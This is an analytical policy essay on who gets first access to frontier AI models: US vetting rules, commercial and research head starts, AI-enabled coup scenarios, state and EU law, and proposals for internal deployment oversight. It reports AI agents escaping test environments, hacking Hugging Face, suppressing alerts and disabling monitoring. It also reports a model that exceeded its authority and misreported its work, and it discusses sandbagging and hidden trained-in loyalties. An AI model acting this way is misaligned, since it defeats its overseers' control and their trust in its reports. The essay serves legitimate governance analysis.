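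The order defines covered models by their capabilities and doesn't mention openness, so exempting open models narrows it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy, and notes that open models don't yet match the best American closed ones. While that remains true, the exemption does limited harm. But if an open model caught up, the government would have no agreed way to examine it before release, and nobody could recall its weights afterwards.

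According to the leaks, officials would also store the model in a high-security environment during their 30 days, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs of who did. Axios doesn't specify whose employees these are, but they are probably the government's, since the order requires protection against insider risk when agencies receive a model. If the limits also applied to the developer's staff, they would interrupt the internal use that revealed the worst problems with Mythos Preview.

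The White House reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Officials can learn more about what customers will get from a nearly finished model, but the developer has less time to fix any problems they find. Because various officials will take part in the reviews, no single office is responsible for them, and a company with a complaint may struggle to work out who made the decision.

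The trusted partner programme was no clearer. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership was possibly one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, and reported widespread confusion about the programme outside the administration. If a business can't find out how officials choose partners, it can't tell whether it has lost its place to a competitor.

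The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By early December there was no sign that the White House had released the framework or a list of trusted partners. Officials met six AI companies on 3 December, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they discussed the separate White House accord on companies' internal controls and doesn't mention the June process.

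It is therefore hard to say how much the framework matters in practice. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an October analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the administration had turned towards letting companies police themselves. But the government still has some part in choosing users. Under the rules Anthropic published that month, organisations that want the fewest restrictions on its hacking models must pass an in-depth review carried out with the US government.

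### The arguments over government selection

Officials have never set out their full reasoning, but the order suggests that they mainly want to give defenders a head start. They may also know from secret intelligence which systems foreign states are targeting, and a developer choosing partners alone would lack that information. This is a good reason to consult the government about partners but a weaker reason to give it a veto, since officials could recommend a hospital without having the power to exclude a bank.

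Thirty days is also a short time for repairs, which already lag far behind the discovery of flaws. A month could still help agencies find the worst flaws in their own systems and prepare for the rest, but most of the benefit would depend on what happened after the model's release.

OpenAI complied with the government's request over GPT-5.6 but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. Sam Altman told employees that the company didn't consider the arrangement sustainable. OpenAI makes money by selling access, so one would expect it to dislike delays. Thirteen days was a short wait, but the 43 days the order could allow would be more than half of the roughly two months between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. When companies release models this often, a month-long review of each one would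 take up a large part of its useful life.

Anthropic objected on different grounds, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. This would give officials more power than the order does in one respect, because they could openly forbid a release, though they would have to give reasons and a company might be able to challenge the decision. Anthropic's position seems more coherent than that of the government, which says it has no power to license models but uses other powers to much the same effect.

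CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the ban but warned of the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The negotiations partly support his concern. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Dario Amodei had reduced friction by taking a hands-off role while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. If access to a model used worldwide depends partly on which executive attends the meeting, companies will struggle to predict the outcome of the next dispute.

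The government might also use its discretion to reward friends and punish critics. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order an imperfect step in the right direction. But he told The Register (*Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*) that its vague criteria and the government's role in choosing partners could let the government use it against companies.

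Londoño's concern was topical because Anthropic, the first company to have its models restricted, was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. However, the evidence that officials were punishing Anthropic is weak. They told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, and they did so within three weeks. They also asked OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the Pentagon at that point, to restrict its model. The danger Londoño describes depends on abuse being hard for outsiders to detect, not on any having happened so far.

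Secrecy makes that worse. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. There is a reasonable case for classifying the benchmark, since a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks could help attackers, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities. Those reasons seem to apply much less to the definition of a covered model, the procedure for choosing partners, or the rules on what officials may do with a model during their 30 days.

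Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that keeping the framework secret favours established companies. The large developers have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the text. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports similar complaints from smaller labs.

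The advantage is real but may be smaller than Stan suggests. Forlini's sources say that some smaller companies attended the August meeting. The framework also exempts open models, and Axios expects it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. The companies that know the rules are mostly the ones that will have to delay their products. Secrecy would most hurt a small developer whose closed model was approaching the frontier, because it might learn of a month's wait only at the last moment, whereas OpenAI could plan for one. Businesses hoping to become trusted partners are also at a disadvantage if a competitor has better contacts in Washington.

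The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* argues more broadly that, judging by the leaks, the framework doesn't address many of the main concerns about AI safety. A cyber review might not detect a model that deceives its users or evades restrictions, which was the problem OpenAI later found in GPT-6.1 Astra. CAISI's agreements with developers allow wider testing, so the government could examine these risks without the framework, but any of the companies could presumably leave those agreements.

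### Allied governments

The foreign-national ban applied equally to allies and rivals. Taken literally, it barred both a British official who had tested Fable 5's safeguards in May and a Chinese intelligence officer. The ban was brief, and the US had reasons to want a simple rule in an emergency, but allied governments learned that American officials could cut them off from a frontier model without notice on a Friday evening.

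It isn't clear whether an allied government can become a trusted partner, because the order neither mentions nor excludes foreign governments. When Axios asked in August, the European Union declined to comment and the UK didn't respond. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had reportedly joined Anthropic's programme in June. After the ban, the programme's foreign partners had to wait for Anthropic and the US government to agree on their access to Mythos 5, while selected American organisations were already using it.

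Britain, by contrast, obtained early access without trying to control who else got it. None of the accounts of AISI's testing describes the institute choosing a company's partners or delaying a release. Developers also risk less by refusing AISI, because Britain can't use American export controls against them.

The British arrangement is more clearly voluntary than the American one, but it gives AISI less influence. AISI couldn't properly test the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released the model anyway. A US agency in the same position could at least have threatened to delay the launch. The British government therefore has less assurance that it will see what it needs to.

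AISI's access also depends on decisions in Washington, because the companies whose models it most wants to test are American. A British agreement with Anthropic wouldn't have let the company ignore the June directive. Allied governments that want dependable early access to a future AGI would therefore need an understanding with the US government as well as with the developer, and nothing published about the trusted-partner programme provides one.

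## What a small group could gain from exclusive use

Officials and developers argue over lists of early users because they expect early use to be valuable. A company might use a head start to win customers, and a developer might use its own model to build the next one sooner. Some researchers also fear that a few people with a much better system than anyone else's could take over a government. There is good evidence about the commercial gains and some about faster model development, but the takeover is hypothetical.

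### Measuring the head start

One rough measure of a system is the length of the tasks it can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. Suppose that this length doubles every d months, and that outsiders get each system g months after insiders do. Then

insiders' task length ÷ outsiders' task length = 2^(g/d)

If d is four months, which is close to recent estimates, the ratios are:

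| Access gap | Length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, limited preview to public release | 13 days | 1.08 |
| Announcement of Claude Mythos Preview to release of Fable 5 | 63 days | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview to release of Fable 5 | 105 days | 1.8 |
| A six-month internal period | 6 months | 2.8 |

On this measure, OpenAI's 20 or so partners had a system that could manage a 65-minute task when the public's could manage a one-hour task. With a six-month gap, insiders' systems could manage a task nearly three times as long as the public's could, such as one taking nearly three days instead of one. That ratio depends heavily on the doubling time, d. It would be 4 if task length doubled every three months, and 1.8 if it doubled every seven.

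The formula assumes steady progress, but models improve in jumps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing models. Anthropic's Glasswing partners therefore probably had a bigger lead in hacking than the formula's estimate of 1.4. They kept a lead after Fable 5 came out, because its safeguards stopped the public from using much of the same ability.

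The formula also leaves out how much of a system each side can run. A partner with a fixed budget can't do what a developer can do with thousands of copies of the same model. In METR's trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI, which suggests that skill matters too. A large organisation may need more than 13 days just to get a new tool through its security review. The real advantage is probably smaller than the ratio for most outside partners, but it may be larger for the developer.

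A small ratio can still matter if one system can do something the others can't. A model that completes the last step of a break-in is worth far more to an attacker than one that fails there, even if the two are only 8% apart.

### Commercial advantage

Early access gives a company a commercial advantage if the model does something customers will pay for, other models can't do it nearly as well, and the company can bring it to market before those models catch up. To keep the advantage after that, the company needs something else, such as customers who find it inconvenient to switch.

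A company can't win customers with a model it doesn't sell, even if it has the model early. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year and became a household name. If the employee was right, Anthropic had such a model for six months before then and gained no market lead from it.

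Stix and colleagues nevertheless expect companies to keep more of their best models to themselves. Doing so stops rivals from building on those models. If AI could do most of a company's work, a developer might also earn more by using its model than by selling access. They imagine a developer going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and a few such firms outcompeting human businesses in almost any industry. This would require AI that works well with very little supervision, which is a much stronger condition than being a few months ahead.

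Part of their argument gives the leading developer a reason to sell to as many people as possible, rather than keep its system for exclusive use. They cite the International AI Safety Report on why AI markets may end up with a single winner. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, but answering a query costs a few cents, so the leader can serve a huge market cheaply. Developers have mostly behaved this way in 2026, restricting their most dangerous models at first and then looking for safe ways to sell them.

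Open models also limit how long a company can charge a high price for the same ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. They say nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the open model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025. The claim about R1 is surely an exaggeration, but it gives an idea of how much open models have improved.

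Anthropic reached that revenue while open models were only months behind, so a short lead can be very profitable if the company keeps renewing it. A partner that gets one model 13 days early can renew its lead only if the developer invites it again.

### Faster AI research

A developer that uses its model for AI research might turn a temporary lead into a growing one. For this to happen, the model must speed up whatever is holding progress back, rivals must lack equally good tools, and the gains must not run out after a few rounds of improvement.

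Stix and colleagues illustrate the possible scale with a short calculation. They start from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which means that developers can reach the same performance a year later with a third of the computation. They then suppose that using AI for research raises this to nine times a year. The time t needed for a normal year's progress is given by

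9^t = 3, so t = 0.5 years

Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles it. At triple the rate, efficiency would improve 27-fold in a year, and a normal year's progress would take four months. They also cite a milder forecast, that AI would make algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. A normal year's progress would then take eight months.

A difference in speed has a much larger effect than a delay in access. The ratio 2^(g/d) stays constant if everyone advances at the same pace. Suppose instead that task length doubles every two months for one developer and every four months for its rivals. After a year, the rivals' systems can do tasks 2^3 = 8 times as long as before, while the developer's can do tasks 2^6 = 64 times as long. The developer's lead has grown by a factor of eight, whatever it was at the start.

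This example makes assumptions that favor the developer. Models improve partly because of better algorithms and partly because companies use more chips and data. Many ideas need large experiments, which take as long to run for an AI researcher as for a human one. The easiest improvements may also come first. Progress keeps accelerating only if each new model speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Stix and colleagues cite a 2025 mathematical analysis that found such acceleration plausible, but this is weak evidence about what will happen in practice.

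There is better evidence that the process has started. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research by August 2026. This shows that Anthropic has handed over a lot of work, but not that it is increasing its lead over rivals with research models of their own. If they all speed up together, a lead may stay the same length in months but give a larger advantage. A two-month lead gives a ratio of 1.4 when d is four months, and 2 when d is two months.

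### How quickly others catch up

If research feedback were already giving the leading companies a growing advantage, everyone else should be falling further behind. Open models offer a partial check on whether this is happening, because anyone can test them.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were on average four months behind the leading closed ones, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It combined many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. This test was lenient, because the open model had to come out ahead in only 5% of simulated reruns of the scoring. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag was six months. With a doubling time d of four months, lags of four and six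 months correspond to ratios of 2 and 2.8.

The leading developers of closed models were closer to one another. In Epoch AI's data, the best released models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159 that spring, with overlapping margins of error. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open models, scored just under 152.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap between open and closed models may be larger than it measured. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Companies also hold back some of their best models, so Epoch AI can't score them. The gap between a developer's staff and people who use open models also includes the time that the staff have the newest model to themselves. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company even announced it.

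The lag in hacking ability is similar or somewhat longer. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on long simulated attacks. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

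There is little sign so far of a runaway lead. The general lag grew by about a month, and AISI's hacking lag shrank. But these comparisons mostly cover released models, so they would miss a lead that a developer kept to itself, which is the case that worries Stix and colleagues most.

### What an AI-enabled coup would require

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the best-known case that exclusive use could lead to political power in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. They note that seizing power has always taken many people. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. Davidson and his colleagues think advanced AI could remove this protection and let a very small group, or even one person, carry out a coup in an established democracy.

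One of their premises is that a few people gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. Very few first users could be in this position. An early-access partner normally uses a model through the developer's service, so the developer can monitor the partner's requests and cut off its access. Exclusive access might be possible for people who control the weights and the safeguards, such as a developer's senior managers or officials who had taken over the company.

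Even these people would need a very large lead. A system that can do tasks 2.8 times as long as any other system can would be very valuable to a company, but it wouldn't obviously let the company defeat a state. This premise therefore depends on a sudden jump in ability or on research feedback strong enough to leave everyone else far behind.

Davidson and his colleagues also suppose that AI can replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. If machines did the work of soldiers and civil servants and obeyed one leader, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. Wider access to AI would do little to prevent this, because a head of state could do it with a model that everyone else has too, as long as only the head of state could command the copies in the army. AI is still a long way from replacing all these people, though. AI agents have taken over a lot of coding at AI companies,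 but a coup would still need people to occupy buildings and arrest opponents.

The third part of the argument is that a developer's leaders could train a system to be secretly loyal to them while behaving normally in tests. The armed forces might then install it without knowing about the loyalty, and if the system helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Grok 3's instruction to ignore certain criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump was a crude precedent, but it was written in ordinary text, and outsiders reported it. A loyalty trained into the weights would not be written out in this way, and testers who didn't know what triggered it might never see it.

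A coup wouldn't need all of these conditions. One that relied on hidden loyalties could succeed even if rivals had equally good models, because the disloyal system would already be in place.

The plotters would also have to trust their AI, because after replacing their human helpers they would have few people left to watch it. A system with its own aims could take power for itself. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authority and misreporting its work, and plotters would have reason to fear the same behaviour. This risk might deter careful plotters, but reckless ones could go ahead and lose control of the system as well.

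### Whether anyone would notice

Stix and colleagues worry that outsiders wouldn't see such a group gaining power. Until now, outsiders have been able to follow AI progress partly by watching companies acquire chips and other hardware. If models improved mainly through better software, a company could advance a long way without acquiring hardware that outsiders would notice.

In one scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. They may intend to misuse it from the start, or begin harmlessly and drift into misuse. The model helps them write persuasive messages, find people's psychological weaknesses and run complicated schemes. Corporate misconduct usually involves many employees and leaves a paper trail, but here the model would do most of the work those employees would otherwise do.

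Drawing on work by Davidson et al., Stix et al. list several ways a small group with exclusive use of an AGI system could overthrow a government. It might exploit military systems that follow illegal orders, hack into automated weapons, develop new weapons in secret, or stop defenders from organising in time. The first two would work only if the armed forces already relied heavily on AI. Stix et al. don't expect regulators or trade unions to be much of an obstacle, because AI companies could act faster than officials can investigate and would employ few people who could go on strike.

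The claim about secrecy is only partly convincing. Better software may need no new buildings, but running millions of copies takes computing power that the company would otherwise sell or use for other research. The group would have to explain that use to colleagues, investors and perhaps a cloud provider. Secrets about AI have also been hard to keep in 2026. Parts of the White House's unpublished framework leaked within a day of officials going over it with companies. Conspirators would presumably be more careful, although they would also have more information to keep secret.

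Power could also shift without anyone plotting to take it. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments might come to depend on a company's AI for important strategic work, giving the company influence that nobody voted for. The NSA's reported use of Mythos Preview during the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic may be a mild example.

### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) discusses whether the first project to build AGI could end up governing the world without anyone having planned it. Forethought describes this short note as closer to work in progress.

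If developers can make an AGI reliably follow their wishes, the obvious choice is to give the project's own board final authority over it. If the AGI then quickly improved itself into a superintelligence, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. The board could still choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

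Forethought says that the outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long this continues and how little the project needs from anyone else. It argues that current evidence can't rule out extreme values for all three, but doesn't claim to know what the values are. Forethought therefore gives a reason to take the possibility seriously but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

The note also describes what could prevent this outcome. Competitors might soon catch up. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and can monitor and take control of it. Other countries could threaten war, or withhold components needed to make chips, until a government-run project gave them the model's weights.

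In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models by sending it a letter. This supports the point about companies, since a company that can't keep its products on sale against its government's wishes isn't close to ruling anyone. The episode is less reassuring about governments, because the officials who can stop a company from misusing a model may be the people best placed to misuse it.

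Forethought would still prefer governments to run the first AGI project, ideally a coalition of democracies under a temporary arrangement. A chief executive or the largest shareholders would probably control a company's AGI, and corporate rules were not designed to govern political power. Several governments could also check one another. Forethought thinks the biggest gain comes from avoiding rule by one person. Replacing one ruler with a system that represents 100 million people increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold. Extending that system to everyone alive increases the number about another 80-fold.

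This preference has a drawback that the note partly acknowledges. A coalition would be harder for others to resist, because it could combine its members' armies and include the whole chip supply chain. Countries left outside might respond by stealing the model, neglecting safety to catch up, or attacking. Forethought therefore wants to promise them large benefits and respect for their sovereignty. Its plan would make a world government less autocratic but somewhat more likely. That could be a good trade-off if very rapid progress is likely, but a bad one if competitors would have caught up anyway.

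### The dangers of sharing widely

Releasing a system as an open model could reduce the danger of too few people having it. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out, and its developer can't recall it.

On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model more than half a year behind the frontier in hacking, had built working attacks on six Firefox releases. It located the flaws using the browser's security fixes, which become public before users receive the update that contains them. Each attack cost about $1,000 to develop and needed only one click from the victim.

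AISI warns that the shrinking lag between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A shorter lag makes a lasting monopoly on AI less likely, but it also means criminals will sooner get the capabilities Glasswing's members had.

Defenders benefit from open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that open models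 can help a skilled defender in an emergency, but the same may not be true for a hospital with one overworked technician and less expertise than an AI company.

A small group loses most of the power that comes from exclusive use once a few independent organisations have comparable systems, because they can expose what the group does and help others resist it. The risk of misuse, however, keeps rising as thousands of unsupervised users are added. Giving several competing companies and public bodies access through a monitored service could therefore remove much of the group's advantage without releasing the weights to everyone, including criminals, though it would not protect a country whose leader already commanded the army's AI.

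## Rules and proposals for governing first access

Most AI law follows product law, in which a company's duties begin when it offers a product to customers. An AI developer may have been using its best model for weeks by then. The EU, California and New York have each tried to cover some of the period before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compares their rules as they stood in January 2026 and finds ways that internal use could escape all of them.

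### When legal duties start

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which can include a developer's own staff using its system in the EU. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, and systems built solely for scientific research. A company that uses a model to develop its next commercial product probably can't rely on the scientific research exemption.

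The Act is less clear about a model on its own than about a system that combines a model with tools and other software. Its main text mentions models only in connection with placing them on the market. But Recital 97, an explanatory passage, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Connecting a model to the developer's code and computers would usually be enough to meet that condition. This reading is untested, and it probably does not cover an American developer whose staff use a model only in California.

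Developers can sign a code of practice that sets out how to meet the Act's duties. Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. For a model that stays inside the company, though, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. The detailed report is due only when the company places the model on the market. This does not fit well with Recital 97, because if using a model internally counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due then too.

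California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with internal use more directly, in nearly identical words. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review these assessments when they decide to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and must send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

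| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Does internal use count? | Probably, if it happens in the EU | Yes | Yes, for models with a link to New York |
| Regular reports | Description of safety procedures, to the EU's AI Office | Quarterly risk summary, to the Office of Emergency Services | Quarterly risk summary, to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
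| Incident reports | Required throughout the model's life | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Neither state defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the amount of computing power or how much the company relies on the results. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small testing group and later opened it to staff generally, so extensive use arguably began at the second step. But five researchers who have a model running experiments day and night might use it more extensively than a thousand employees who ask it for help with email.

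None of these rules requires a company to report to the government before its staff start using a particular model. A quarterly summary could arrive up to three months later. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after first using it internally, so a model can go from its first internal users to outside partners between two summaries. A company must also publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model, and both states define deployment as making the model available to a third party. On that wording, the report seems to be due before the first early-access partner gets the model, rather than before the public launch.

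Internal models also change between reports, and the company largely decides which changes matter. Suppose that staff retrain a model 30 times in a quarter, and that each round improves some dangerous skill by 2%. The company might honestly consider every one of these changes too small to report, but together they come to

1.02^30 ≈ 1.81

so by the end of the quarter the model would be 81% better at it. The numbers are only an illustration. The EU's code partly addresses the problem by naming new tools and extra computing power as reasons to update an assessment, but the developer still judges whether its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined".

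SB 53 holds companies to their own policies, which can leave much to their judgement and gives them a reason to write vague policies. In February 2026, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards in question weren't required because the model lacked long-range autonomy (Fortune, 2026). It based this on indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts, and had said that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. OpenAI may have been right about the model, but an official who wanted to prove otherwise would have had to rely mostly on evidence from OpenAI, about a standard that OpenAI had written.

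The state summaries have a similar weakness, because they don't have to include the test results behind them and neither law sets up a way to check them. New York will at least know which companies to ask, since large developers must register there and renew every two years, but California has no register.

A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go much further by letting the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But its ban on deploying a model without complying covers only models that leave the developer's custody. Officials also could not ask for an internal model unless they knew it existed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that a company could break the bill's rules for years with a model it never released, and that officials might find out only if an employee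 told them.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a broader promise on 29 September 2026, when their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord as a one-page agreement and reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

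Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the monitoring applies "during training and deployment". It should therefore begin before the first ordinary employee uses a model, earlier than most duties in state law. But the accord has no rules on who gets a model first or what they may do with it.

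Government officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, as CNA (2026) reports. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced how it will bring in controls to stop models from reaching computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance.

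ITPro also connects OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators to the accord, but these agreements may not be enough to meet the December deadline. The accord's auditor has to assess whether a company's controls work as intended. Most of OpenAI's evaluators have narrower tasks, and the scope of the one assessment of its monitoring wasn't settled.

None of these commitments is legally enforceable, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify one method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two companies could both claim to meet the minimum standards while doing quite different things. The companies have some reason to keep their word, since the same administration took Anthropic's best models off the market in June, but that pressure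 depends on officials' mood and would be hard to predict. The accord suggests that its steps may later be worth turning into law.

### California's case against OpenAI

A promise that nobody can enforce directly may still matter in court if a company misleads the public about keeping it. California is making this kind of argument about OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November, the day it announced its evaluator agreements, over the break-in at Hugging Face.

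The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it was training and testing, while assuring the public that it kept these tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped their test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies, and says the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents.

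Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes a further allegation relevant to staff use. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The state still has to prove its claims. The figure of 80 incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious, which is one reason the refusal to describe them matters.

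The suit relies on California's public-nuisance and unfair-competition laws, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The title page of the complaint doesn't list SB 53, even though that law was written for frontier developers. SB 53 may still come into the case, because an unfair-competition claim can draw on breaches of other laws. Even so, California's choice suggests that general laws may be as useful as SB 53 against careless internal testing. If California wins on the claim that OpenAI misled the public, companies would have to be more careful about claiming to comply with the accord, and they might also promise less.

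### Limiting which staff can use a model

In April 2025, before most of these laws existed, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed rules for companies to follow when using their own models internally. The rules would apply only when tests show that a model has reached a preset level of danger. Stix and colleagues recognise that a model might avoid triggering the rules by deliberately doing badly in the tests. They want companies to test for this kind of deception before staff use the model, and to check whether their safeguards would hold if the tests missed it.

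Under one proposal, a company would write an internal usage policy that gives full access to selected staff who need it, such as security researchers, and little or none to others, such as the sales team. The policy would also cover AI systems that use the model. As models became more capable, fewer people would have access, and they might need training or security clearance. The company could enforce the policy with login keys that expire, limits on the number of requests, and a requirement that two people approve certain actions. It could also limit how much critical code the model writes on its own.

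These restrictions would make it harder for a careless or malicious employee to do serious damage, but they would also slow the company down. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, a strict limit on AI-written code would disrupt nearly everyone's work.

A more serious objection is that if only a few trusted people use a dangerous model, the company may learn about the danger later, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Those few people would also gain an advantage over their colleagues. A company could avoid part of this trade-off by separating access from permissions. Many staff could use the model in a closed, monitored environment, while very few could change its instructions, retrain it or connect it to important systems. Stix and colleagues allow for something like this, since their middle tier can include access to only specific features.

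### A board that can say no

In February 2026, after a 24-hour review, research leaders at Anthropic decided whether staff could use Mythos Preview at all. They knew the model well, but they also ran the research it would speed up.

Stix and colleagues would split the job between two groups. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and policy staff would test the model, put the restrictions in place and write a report. An independent Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report, consult outside experts if unsure, and make the final decision on whether to approve the model. If it did, it would also write the usage policy. The board could review daily use afterwards, audit who has access and ask for new tests when the model changes.

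This would take time, and a board of part-time outsiders could easily delay a company that produces new versions of a model every few days. The board would probably have to approve a range of changes in advance and look closely only at versions that go beyond it. The company would then have to judge which versions those are, which brings back some of the discretion that weakens the state laws.

It is also doubtful that a company would obey a board it had appointed. Stix and colleagues concede that outside boards can fail, because others may be able to disband or overrule them, and cite what happened to OpenAI's previous board. An independent board can also know too little. When Nathan Labenz raised his concerns about GPT-4 in 2022, the board member he spoke to had never used the model.

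The board committees in the White House accord are a weaker version of this proposal. They receive reports and see that problems get fixed, but the accord does not give them the power to stop staff from using a model. Adding that power would be a fairly easy improvement, because the companies have already promised to create the committees.

Stix and colleagues' alternative is to fill the board with government officials once a model becomes a matter of national security. These officials wouldn't own shares in the company or report to its chief executive, but they would control first use of a system that their own agencies might want. The June executive order on early government access has already raised similar worries about officials choosing who gets a model.

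### Reporting to the government before staff use a model

Stix and colleagues also want companies to tell selected government agencies about a dangerous model before staff start to use it. The company would send a system card like those that developers publish at launch, along with test results, a description of the safeguards and the policy on who may use the model. In serious cases it would add a safety case, a structured argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in its planned use. The company and the government would also plan together what to do if that argument proved wrong.

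This would fix the most obvious problem with quarterly summaries, that they can arrive after the risky period has started. In return, the government could help protect the company's data centres or speed up its access to electricity. The public would get only an outline of the rules, because Stix and colleagues fear that news of a very capable internal model could intensify the race between developers.

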